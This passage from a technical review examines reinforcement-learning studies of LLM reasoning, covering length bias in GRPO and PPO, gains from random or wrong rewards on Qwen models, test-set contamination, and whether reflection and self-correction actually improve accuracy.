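Practical advice on this point can be wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, attributes growing responses to averaging over all tokens and recommends averaging within each response first. But that method divides by each response's length, which Liu and colleagues identified as the problem. The guide explains that a long wrong answer spreads its penalty thinly across its tokens, but this happens under the method it recommends. A paper's description of its algorithm may be no more reliable, so a check for length bias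 should include the line of code that does the averaging.

### Growth that comes from wrong answers

Fatemi and colleagues tested whether responses would get longer when better reasoning could hardly be the reason. They used PPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model from which ProRL started, on four olympiad problems chosen because the model never solved them, even with extensive sampling. Every response therefore got a reward of −0.5. As training reduced the loss, responses got longer.

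The proposed explanation starts from how PPO spreads a reward over a response. At the usual setting, the effect of the final reward shrinks by 5% with each token further back. A reward of −0.5 at the end therefore amounts to a total penalty of about 0.5/0.05 = 10, however long the response is. The total is fixed, so longer failures have a lower average penalty, at 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens and 0.001 over 10,000. The calculation assumes that PPO's second network hasn't already predicted the failure, since a perfect prediction would reduce the penalty to zero.

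This shows that responses can grow even when none of them succeed, but training on four impossible problems is very different from normal training. The result also doesn't directly apply to GRPO, which gives every response an advantage of zero when all of them fail. When Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on four such problems, only the penalty for moving away from the starting model was left to drive training, and responses collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens.

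For GRPO, they offer a different argument, based on the token that ends a response. The update makes that token less likely in wrong answers, so the model tends to keep writing where it previously stopped, and more likely in right answers. This argument doesn't depend on dividing by length, so it would also apply to Dr. GRPO. But because the advantages in a group sum to zero, these effects should roughly cancel unless right and wrong answers end in different kinds of places.

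In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) attribute longer answers to a training formula that gives every token equal credit, whether or not it helped, and then divides that credit by the answer's length. They tested a simpler method that makes right answers more likely and wrong answers less likely, without calculating advantages. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. Under both GRPO and the simpler method, right answers grew slightly longer, while wrong answers first shrank and then grew substantially. When the team trained on right answers alone, lengths stayed fairly steady.

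Training on wrong answers evidently contributed to the growth in length, but it also contributed to accuracy. The model reached 71.4% with GRPO and only 53.6% when it learned from right answers alone, so some of the extra length may have come with useful learning. A smaller model showed the reverse, with 37.7% under GRPO and 44.0% from right answers alone. The experiment also can't separate the effect of equal credit from that of the length division, because leaving out wrong answers means that neither is applied to them. A run that kept the wrong answers and dropped only the division would help separate the two.

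Mu and colleagues came close to this comparison. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on only its right answers or only its wrong ones, then reduced the limit on response length from 32,768 tokens to 8,192. On AIME 2024, the shorter limit lowered the score of the model trained on wrong answers by 5.3 points and that of the model trained on right answers by 3.8. After they removed the length bias from the training formula, the drops were 4.9 and 3.7 points. The model trained on wrong answers thus still depended slightly more on long responses. The difference is small, but it also appeared on a second benchmark.

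### Longer answers to questions the model already solves

Training on hard questions can also change how a model answers easy ones. In *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and selected test questions that it answered correctly in at least 28 of 32 tries at a given point in training. They followed this fixed set of questions through the rest of the run. Accuracy stayed about level while responses kept growing. By step 400, responses were 40% to 45% longer than the shortest average length at which the model had met the same standard of accuracy.

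In one set of 26 such questions, reflective words and repeated phrases also became more frequent. This matters for the claims about R1-Zero because a rising count of words like "wait" would normally suggest more self-correction, but there was hardly anything left to correct on these questions.

Wan and colleagues attribute the growth to the lack of any training signal from solved questions, which leaves nothing to keep those answers short while updates from harder questions change the shared weights. When they trained only on questions that the base model solved in at most four of eight tries, the excess length at step 400 rose to between 50% and 58%. Overall accuracy improved by 11.8 points in both runs, so the extra length brought no benefit on average. An unbiased formula might not prevent this kind of growth, because it also gives solved questions an advantage of zero.

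### Separating useful length from the rest

A team that wants to credit longer responses to better deliberation should first repeat the training with an unbiased formula, using the same base model and questions. Ideally it would train four versions, with both divisions, with each one alone and with neither. If the responses no longer grow and accuracy stays the same, the formula caused the growth. If some growth remains, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the team still has to find out whether the extra text helps.

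A study should also plot the lengths of right and wrong answers separately, for a fixed set of questions. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens on easy questions and 2,000 on hard ones, and at first gets only the easy ones right. If it then learns to solve an equal number of hard ones, the average length of its right answers rises from 500 to 1,250, although no response has become longer. The same problem makes it hard to interpret Fatemi and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 3,518 tokens in right answers on MATH-500 and 11,519 in wrong ones. Long responses may be more prone to error, but hard questions also require more work and produce more mistakes.

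Measurements of R1-Zero suggest that the length bias was not the main reason its responses grew. Liu and colleagues compared it with its base model on 500 MATH questions. The average right answer grew from 621 to 4,965 characters and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206, both about eightfold. The bias by itself should have made right answers shorter. R1-Zero did solve harder questions than its base model, but even the base model's wrong answers averaged only about 1,000 characters, so the harder questions can't account for right answers of nearly 5,000. Training that lengthened wrong answers may also have lengthened right ones, since the same weights produce both, but it would be surprising if this made right answers grow by as large a factor.

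*R²PO* (2026) reports a pattern closer to what the bias predicts. Under GRPO, correct answers stayed at about 212 tokens between an early checkpoint and a later one, while wrong answers grew from 281 to 295. This evidence is weak because the measurement covered only 100 grade-school problems, and a trained model is likely to get few of them wrong.

Comparisons between models also need equal token budgets. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark results, Oat-Zero-7B averaged 51.4% with a limit of 3,000 tokens and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B only 28.5%, but the distilled model reached 54.7% when the limit was 8,000. A tight limit penalizes a model that needs more tokens to finish, while a generous one can hide that it uses several times as much text. The fairest comparison lets the model with shorter responses use its leftover tokens for more attempts, then scores its most common answer. If one long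 response does no better than four short ones of the same total length, the model has gained little from deliberating at length. Wang and colleagues used an equal-budget comparison for a similar purpose in their work on opening cues.

The most direct test is to remove the extra text and see whether accuracy falls. Fatemi and colleagues shortened the responses of two distilled models with a second round of PPO on eight problems that the models could sometimes solve.

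| Model and test | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 84.2% → 81.0% |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 32.5% → 30.0% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 3,718 → 2,041 | 92.9% → 90.3% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 10,510 → 6,632 | 53.3% → 51.7% |

Much of the text was evidently unnecessary for most questions. Accuracy fell in all four of these comparisons and in two more on another mathematics test, although Fatemi and colleagues describe it as stable. The losses were only one to three points, but their consistency suggests that some of the removed text had been useful. The second round also changed the models' weights, so it didn't test the effect of removing text alone.

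*ExpThink* (2026) gives a more extreme figure. During one training run, the shortest correct response found so far for each question averaged about 1,000 tokens, while the average response had about 6,300. This gap exaggerates how much text the model could do without, because the shortest success among many attempts may be a lucky guess or an unusually direct solution, and there was no way to predict which short attempt would work.

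The method used to shorten answers can also affect accuracy. Wan and colleagues trained a model to search for information over several steps and added a penalty for length. The penalty removed nearly all the excess length on easy questions, but overall accuracy fell from 29.5% to 22.6%. They then tried a gentler method. It left ordinary training in place for unsolved questions and kept answers to solved ones close to those of a slightly older version of the model. This removed more than half of the excess, and accuracy was 30.7%. In mathematics, the same method shortened responses to easy questions from 997 to 859 tokens, while those to hard questions grew from 2,329 to 2,511. Average accuracy was 44.2%, compared with 42.9% under ordinary training.

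## Training with random or wrong rewards

Researchers can test how much of an improvement comes from learning which answers are right by keeping the model, questions and algorithm the same but giving rewards unrelated to correctness. Rescorla's random schedule is the equivalent control in animal experiments. If accuracy or the frequency of some behavior rises as much as it does with correct rewards, the model didn't need to learn which answers are right to produce that rise.

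### Five rewards for the same model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known version of this experiment in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, sampled 16 responses per question, and varied only the rule that decides whether a response earns a reward of 1 or 0. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
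|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | its answer is right | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 points |
| Wrong label | it matches that most common answer, using only questions where that answer is wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | a virtual coin comes up heads | 21.4 points |
| Format | it contains a boxed answer, right or wrong | 13.8 points |

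Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Shao and colleagues suggest that wrong labels helped partly because many are close to the right answer, so a response that matches one may contain mostly correct reasoning. To match, a response must also state an answer that the scoring program can read.

The starting score was low, which inflates all five gains. When the team added a paragraph of "lorem ipsum", a meaningless placeholder text, to the prompt, the untrained model scored 68.8%, only two points below the model trained on random rewards. Nearly all of the random-reward gain was therefore available without training, although other meaningless prompts didn't always help. Chandak and colleagues included *Spurious Rewards* in their audit. Measured against the standardized baseline of 64.3%, the gain from random rewards would have been about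 6.5 points.

The team then repeated the training with eight other models. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved with correct and majority-vote rewards, but random, wrong-label and format rewards left it no better or made it worse. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods that need few or no correct answers. These too worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others, which tests on Qwen alone would not have revealed.

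### Answers written as code

Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that could explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B was different. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained Python code, although the model could not run code. It wrote a program and then predicted the output. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time. The paper gives three different figures for responses without code (28%, 29% and 35%), of which 28% best fits the overall score.

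With random rewards, the share of responses with code rose to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, an increase equal to roughly half of the reported gain. This estimate is rough because the questions on which the model started using code may have been unusually easy or hard.

The team also tested the effect of code directly by making the untrained model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Making code more common evidently helps only a model that is already good at solving problems with code.

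Code explains only part of the improvement. Another experiment rewarded responses only if they met the original condition and contained no Python. The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-label reward raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. Other useful habits may have become more common instead. For example, Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves, and rewarding them only for avoiding repetition also improved their scores.

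With correct rewards, the share of answers that used code rose sharply at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. So even where correct and random rewards lead to similar scores, they seem to change the model differently.

### Why random rewards aren't neutral

GRPO compares each response with its group, so most rewarded answers being right does not explain why random rewards work. Suppose 12 of 16 responses are right and coin flips reward exactly half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. Six right answers get an advantage of +1 and six get −1, so the pushes on right answers cancel out.

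The same holds on average for any random reward. The advantage A doesn't depend on the response and averages zero, so without clipping the average update is

E[A × ∇ρ] = E[A] × E[∇ρ] = 0

Here ρ is again a token's probability ratio from the GRPO formula, and ∇ρ is the change in the weights that would increase ρ fastest.

Clipping upsets this balance. In these experiments, the software made eight updates from each batch of responses, so after the first update ρ was no longer exactly 1. With ε = 0.2, three things can happen:

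- *ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2.* Positive and negative advantages both count, and they cancel out on average.
- *ρ is above 1.2.* The formula ignores positive advantages but still counts negative ones, so the average push is downward.
- *ρ is below 0.8.* The formula ignores negative advantages but still counts positive ones, so the average push is upward.

Clipping therefore pulls each token's probability back toward its earlier value, but it gives likely tokens much more room to move. If a token's earlier probability was 0.85, clipping would push it down only above 1.02, which no probability can reach. If it was 0.02, clipping pushes it down above 0.024 and up below 0.016. Shao and colleagues argue that, over many steps, this difference leads the model to do more of what it already tended to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes writing code.

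The frequency of rewards made little difference. Rewarding 70%, 30% or 0.1% of responses eventually raised MATH-500 accuracy by 15 to 20 points. At 0.1%, fewer than 2% of groups contained any reward, and the rest had no effect on the model.

### The dispute over clipping

To test this explanation, Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping by deleting it from the code, enlarging the batch used for each update, or collecting fewer responses at a time. The last two methods leave only one update per set of collected responses, so ρ stays at 1 and clipping never applies. Random rewards reliably raised accuracy and the use of code with clipping, but produced no meaningful improvement on average without it.

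The ablation is less clear than that average suggests. When the team deleted clipping from the code, results varied widely between seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy. The runs with altered batches were more stable, but they made only an eighth as many updates, which could itself explain why they changed so little. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but they present clipping as the explanation in the abstract of a February 2026 revision.

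Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reached nearly the opposite result. They trained the same model on random rewards with almost the same settings. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens at any point in training. They calculated that the ordinary part of the training signal was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping can't explain the model's improvement.

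The calculation is less convincing than the experiment. With random rewards, the ordinary part of the signal is noise that averages out, while the correction may keep pushing in one direction. If it always did, a correction 17 times smaller than the noise would add up to match the accumulated noise after about 17², or 289, responses, far fewer than the 2,048 used in a single training step of this experiment. The runs that improved without clipping show that clipping isn't necessary, but they are compatible with the lucky unclipped runs that Shao and colleagues saw. The two teams mainly disagree about how often such runs occur.

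Chen and colleagues found that the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over different responses, fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder AIME problems, accuracy fluctuated without improving much. Concentrating probability on the model's most likely answers presumably helps only when those answers are mostly right.

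According to Chen and colleagues, a third team (Oertell et al., 2025) found that random rewards gave no consistent improvement and could make a model worse. Oertell's team used different training questions, a limit of 1,024 tokens, half the batch size and updates a fifth as large, so their result may only mean that the effect depends on the settings.

Random feedback can help even without training. *TR-ICRL* (2026) puts reward messages in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so clipping can't play any part in its results. Qwen2.5-7B did better with random messages than with none, but worse than with real ones. The proposed reason is that the model usually gets hard questions wrong, so a random message saying its answer is wrong is often true and leads to a useful second attempt.

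### Test problems in the training data

The gains from random rewards were smaller on newer problems. On AIME 2024, random and wrong-label rewards each added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's release, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen had been trained on the older problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue the text.

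| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: reproduced the rest exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: gave the right answer | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025: reproduced the rest exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025: gave the right answer | 2.0% | 1.0% |

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the original question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Nothing in the opening words points to 2²⁴, so this is very strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data. It is stronger than the evidence from a similar test by Tu and colleagues, which revealed more of each problem.

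It is harder to show that this memorization caused the gains from random rewards. Wu and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems of any length from random numbers, so that no model could have seen them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on another 300, separately for five-step and ten-step problems.

The answers often have many decimal places, so a model would almost never earn an all-or-nothing reward. The team used a graded one instead, where a is the model's answer, b is the right answer and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

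r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

If the right answer is 8,586, an answer of 8,586.5 earns about 0.75 and an answer of 8,600 still earns about 0.5.

With correct rewards, performance rose steadily and passed the untrained model's average score when only the best of its 16 tries at each problem counted. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most a small gain on five-step problems, which mostly disappeared on ten-step ones. Inverted rewards, which favor worse answers, quickly ruined performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help Qwen on MATH-500 by bringing out memorized answers.

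This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because the arithmetic runs differ from the MATH-500 runs not only in using new problems but also in using a different kind of task, far fewer training questions and a graded reward. Random rewards might fail on long decimal calculations even if the model had seen similar ones. The AIME comparison is cleaner because it tests the same trained models on an older and a newer edition of the same competition, though each edition has only 30 questions.

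Memorized answers also can't explain everything that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does. Shao and colleagues found that the model still solved familiar problems after they changed the numbers, but stopped using code when they retold the problem as a different story. It may have memorized methods along with answers. Wu and colleagues' explanation also relies on clipping, which allows the very likely tokens in memorized answers to become even more likely. So the two teams disagree mainly about whether random rewards bring out memorized answers or a habit of writing code, and both may be right.

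*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular network layers that supposedly switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. Better formatting or luck could produce the same change, so this definition assumes much of what the analysis is meant to show.

Chen and colleagues object that random rewards can help without contamination, because they also helped two models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. One was a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. But Chen and colleagues report that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500, so results from this model can't rule out contamination. The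 starting score is also suspiciously low, because Fatemi and colleagues measured 92.9% for a similar distilled model with 7 billion weights. Part of the gain may have come from better formatting or from finishing more responses within the token limit.

They attribute the pattern to model strength. If n of G responses are right, random rewards lower the right answers' total advantage by an average of n(G − n)/G, compared with correct rewards. For 16 responses, the reduction is 4 when eight are right but only 1.75 when fourteen are, so training should be less erratic for a strong model. But n(G − n)/G is also the total advantage that correct rewards would have given those answers, so random rewards leave them with none on average, and the formula can't explain why any model improves.

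### Choosing the models, rewards and problems

Before claiming that correct rewards improved a model, researchers should compare them with random rewards, and repeat the comparison several times because chance strongly affects the results. In a summary for the 2026 ICML conference, Shao and colleagues recommend this control, along with tests on different model families. The effect of correctness is the difference between the gains from the two kinds of training. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, this was 7.7 points of the 29.1-point gain with correct rewards. If the claim is about self-correction, researchers should count successful corrections as well as right answers under both rewards. A similar rise in corrections under both would mean that the model didn't need correct rewards to correct itself more often, though correct rewards might still make the corrections more useful.

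Results from one model family aren't enough to credit or dismiss correct rewards. Random rewards look almost as good as correct ones in tests on Qwen alone, but useless in tests on OLMo alone. Experiments should include at least one family whose base model doesn't already have the behavior in question.

The test problems should be newer than all of the model's training data, including the data used before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates of AIME 2022 and 2023 problems from their reinforcement-learning questions, but the base model could still have seen those problems in earlier training. Generated problems avoid this risk and also let researchers test whether training carries over to harder tasks.

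Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, generated tasks in four algebraic systems and trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with correct rewards on single operations only. They then tested the models on problems that chained two to five operations. Success rates on these longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

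Memory of the test problems can't explain this improvement. Wang and colleagues call it a new capability because, after training, the models reliably solved some problems they had previously failed in all 128 tries. But 128 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3%, so the models may already have been able to solve those problems occasionally. The results show more clearly that practice on single steps can make long solutions practical. Training copies of the same models on random rewards would show how much of the benefit of that practice depends on rewarding the right answers.

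## Recording when models change approach, and whether it helps

Comparing rewards can show what made a behavior more common, but not whether the behavior helps the model. Researchers test that by recording where responses change course and checking how those responses end. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did this for more than a million responses, collected at regular points during training.

### A million responses

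They used GRPO to train three models that could already follow instructions, and tested them every 50 steps. They trained a separate copy of their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for each of three tasks, and tested the copies on 500 MATH problems, 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 boards of Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle in which the player frees a trapped car. At each of 20 checkpoints, they sampled eight responses per item at each of four temperatures, for a total of 723,200 responses. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B only on the MATH problems, at ten checkpoints each, which added 320,000 responses.

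To find reasoning shifts, a program first searched each response for phrases such as "wait", "scratch that" and "dead end". If it found one, GPT-4o checked the reasoning for a real rejection or change of the earlier plan. Unclear verdicts counted as no shift.

Shifts in approach occurred in 6.31% of all responses. Qwen2.5-1.5B was correct in 2.57% of responses with a shift and 16.44% of those without one. Shifts did not become more frequent or more useful during training. Full "aha" events, which also require earlier failure, few earlier shifts and a gain in accuracy, were rarer still. In mathematics, they occurred in 0.05% to 0.57% of problem-checkpoint pairs, depending on temperature. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are "symptoms of unstable inference behavior" and not a way for the model to correct itself.

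### Why responses with shifts score lower

The pooled comparison mixes three tasks of very different difficulty.

| Task | Responses with a shift | Correct with a shift | Correct without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Rush Hour accounts for about 83% of the responses with shifts and almost none of the correct answers. Even if responses with a shift were right as often as the others on each task, their pooled accuracy would be only 5.2%, compared with 16.4% for the rest, because so many of them are in Rush Hour. About 11 of the 14 points in the pooled gap therefore come from how shifts are distributed across tasks.

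The same thing can happen within a single subject. In this invented example, responses with reflection are more accurate on both easy and hard problems, but the model reflects much more often on the hard ones.

| | With reflection | Without reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 95 of 100 correct (95%) | 810 of 900 correct (90%) |
| Hard problems | 240 of 800 correct (30%) | 40 of 200 correct (20%) |
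| All problems | 335 of 900 correct (37%) | 850 of 1,100 correct (77%) |

The bottom row alone makes reflection look disastrous. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and comparing responses to the same problem avoids it.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did this too, with a regression that gives each problem its own baseline and adjusts for the stage of training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B in mathematics at a temperature of 0.7, the raw gap was 11.8 points, but the gap within problems was 6.2. For the larger models, with all temperatures combined, it fell from 37.9 points to 8.3 (Qwen2.5-7B) and from 17.6 to 5.3 (Llama-3.1-8B). Which problems the shifts occurred on therefore accounts for nearly half of the raw gap in the smallest model and more than two thirds of it in the other two. In crosswords, the adjusted estimate favored shifts by 3.3 points when temperatures were combined, though this could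 easily be chance.

The exact size of the remaining gap is uncertain. At lower temperatures, Qwen2.5-1.5B's raw gaps in mathematics were larger, between 18.6 and 23.6 points, but the adjusted gaps were only 0.3 to 1.1 points. All the adjusted estimates for mathematics are negative, so the gap's direction is better supported than its size.

Even if responses to the same problem are less accurate when they contain a shift, this doesn't show that shifts cause errors, because shifts may be more likely when a response is already going badly. Suppose a model answers one problem 100 times. In 60 responses it starts with a sound approach, never shifts and gets the right answer. The other 40 start badly. Of these, 20 shift and five of them reach the right answer, while the 20 that don't shift are all wrong. Responses with a shift are then right 25% of the time and those without one 75% of the time,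 even though shifting corrected five answers and caused no errors.

Another result in the paper also suggests that problem difficulty plays a role. The team had the models answer each problem a second time after a reminder to reconsider, and sorted the second answers by whether the first response contained a shift. With Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.7, the gap was 17.7 points in the first answers and 14.4 in the second. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro present this as a sign that their finding doesn't depend on looking only at first answers. The gap would also be expected to persist if shifts mostly occur on problems that are hard for the model.

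### How far the result reaches

The experiment is a weak test of what large-scale reinforcement learning does, because its training changed the models so little. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 31% to 35% in mathematics and from 7.7% to 10% on crosswords, and it solved almost no Rush Hour boards before or after training. The largest gain was about eight points, for Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by comparison, gained more than 55 points on AIME 2024. If useful shifts appear only after training that successful, this study would have missed them.

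The prompts also instructed the model to produce the behavior under study. The mathematics prompt told it to repeat its steps if it found an error, and to stay within 750 tokens. The crossword prompt told it to start again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a check failed, and included a worked example for the clue "Shoe liner at home on fish", in which a wrong attempt leads to the right answer, INSOLE.

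One of the four crossword "aha" events that the paper prints uses that same clue. The model's response repeats the worked example almost word for word, including the failed attempt. The solution was already in the prompt, so this event is copying rather than insight.

In each of the five printed mathematics events, only one of eight responses contained a shift and only one was correct, supposedly the same one, so a single response decided whether the event counted. But two of the printed answers can't be right. One problem asks for a sum of absolute values of integers, and the printed answer is −1/27. Another asks for sin³ 18° + sin² 18°, which is 1/8, and the printed answer is −1/8.

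Scoring errors like these barely affect an average over hundreds of thousands of responses, but they matter a great deal for events this rare. Some of the counted events also show an average loss of accuracy, which the third condition of the definition should exclude. Genuine events may be even rarer than the paper estimates.

The team also tested DeepSeek-R1 itself, which would be a better test of the original claim. The paper reports incompatible shift rates for R1 on MATH-500, 0.00% to 0.25% in the main text and 4.70% to 5.17% in the tables. R1's accuracy without a shift was only about 54%. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured 98.4% for a later version of R1 on the same problems, with responses averaging about 4,400 tokens. The 750-token limit may explain the difference if it also applied to R1. In that case, we can infer little from the test about how R1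 reasons when allowed longer responses.

### Counting answers that change

Kang and colleagues checked whether the answer improved within each response, rather than comparing responses with and without reflection. A language model marked every line that gave a possible final answer, and a program checked whether each one was right. They counted everything after the first answer as reflection. They applied this method to eight reasoning models and five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 responses per model.

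More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

| Model | MATH-500, first → final answer | AIME 2025, first → final answer | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67.9% → 70.8% | 81.2% → 84.7% |
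| gpt-oss-20b | 90.9% → 93.9% | 74.5% → 77.0% | 79.3% → 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.2% → 98.4% | 85.8% → 86.2% | 89.1% → 90.6% |

The 2% figure understates how useful correction is, because most first answers were already right. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-0528 got 4.8% of its first answers wrong but only 1.6% of its final ones. Reflection apparently removed two thirds of the errors there, but it removed almost none on AIME 2025.

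Some of these repairs may be marking errors. People who checked 426 of the marked answers judged 94% of them correct. If the marking model mislabeled an intermediate result as an answer, the analysis would record a wrong first try and a later correction that never happened. Such errors could matter most on MATH-500, where few first answers were wrong.

Kang and colleagues also used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it produced an answer. Average accuracy fell by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points estimated from the counts. On MATH-500 it fell by 3.0 points, compared with an estimated 5.2, so some of the apparent repairs there may not have been real. Stopping early still raised the MATH-500 error rate from 2.6% to 5.6%, so the text after the first answer was evidently useful, although much of it was unnecessary because the answer was already right.

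The models reflected more on easier problems, the reverse of the invented example. Qwen3-8B gave an average of 6.9 answers per response on the easier MATH-500 and 4.3 on AIME 2024. Pooling these problems would therefore make reflection look more helpful than it is. Researchers can't assume that selection by difficulty always biases results in the same direction.

Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 points in the larger one, while the gain from reflection rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. This is the most direct evidence here against crediting the improvement to self-correction. But both models had already been trained on long written reasoning, so the result may not hold for training that starts from a base model.

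This method also counts everything before the first answer as part of the first try. If a model abandons a bad approach halfway through and then answers correctly, Kang and colleagues would record no correction. DeepSeek's "aha moment" is such a case, since the model in the printed passage breaks off and starts again before giving any answer. Better first tries could therefore be due partly to better self-correction.

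### Right answers that become wrong

Counting only successful corrections leaves out cases where a model reaches the right answer, then reflects and changes it to a wrong one. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, calls this an "Oops Moment". In one of its examples, the model reached the correct answer, 3507, wrote "Wait, let me double check", added conditions that weren't in the problem and answered 15. Liu and colleagues had already found similar cases in base models.

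*FIPO* (Yang, 2026) reports that during training of Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, successful corrections occurred in about 1% of the responses and harmful ones in nearly 3%. Language models did the labeling, which used about 40,000 hours of processor time.

If these figures are right, this model lost about two points more by reflecting after a correct intermediate answer than it gained from successful corrections. Kang and colleagues found a net benefit on average in all eight of their models, although final answers were slightly worse than first ones on a few individual tests. The difference could come from the models, since Qwen Pilot looked at responses produced during training and Kang and colleagues tested finished models. It could also come from the labels, because a number that happens to match the right answer may appear in a response before the model has settled on an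 answer.

A 3% rate also doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the harm. Showing that would require the same count for the base model, as well as the number of right and wrong intermediate answers. A model whose intermediate answers are right 90% of the time has nine times as many chances to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one.

### Comparing revision with a fresh attempt

A model can correct many of its wrong answers without becoming more accurate overall. Suppose it solves a problem 60% of the time, and it revises by ignoring its first answer and trying again. It will correct 60% of its wrong answers and spoil 40% of its right ones. On average, 24% of responses change from wrong to right and 24% from right to wrong, so accuracy stays the same. Revision therefore has to do better than a fresh second attempt before it counts as more than resampling.

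The methods being compared must also use the same amount of computation. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made this argument about earlier models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One popular method had several copies of a model criticize each other's answers. On grade-school word problems, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7% to 83.0%, using nine responses in total. But taking the most common answer from nine independent responses gave 88.2%, so the method had helped mainly by generating more answers.

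Huang and colleagues also found that some earlier studies had used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. With this help, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.8% to 89.7% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. Random guessing would do nearly as well, because each question has only five options, and a program that replaced wrong answers by guessing among the remaining options would fix half of them in two rounds and reach 87.9%. Without the help, GPT-3.5 fell to 41.8% after two rounds of revision.

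A third comparison was unfair because of its instructions. In a writing task, earlier researchers didn't tell the model to include every word on a list until they asked it to revise. Revision seemed to raise the share of words it used from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the model used 81.8% of the words without revising, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

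These results predate the widespread use of reasoning models, and later training did improve revision. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, which rewards a model for improving between its first and second attempts. After this training, the model's second attempts on MATH were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. It fixed 14.5% of its wrong first answers, up from 9.5% before training. It changed a right answer to a wrong one on 1.4% of all problems, down from 15.8%.

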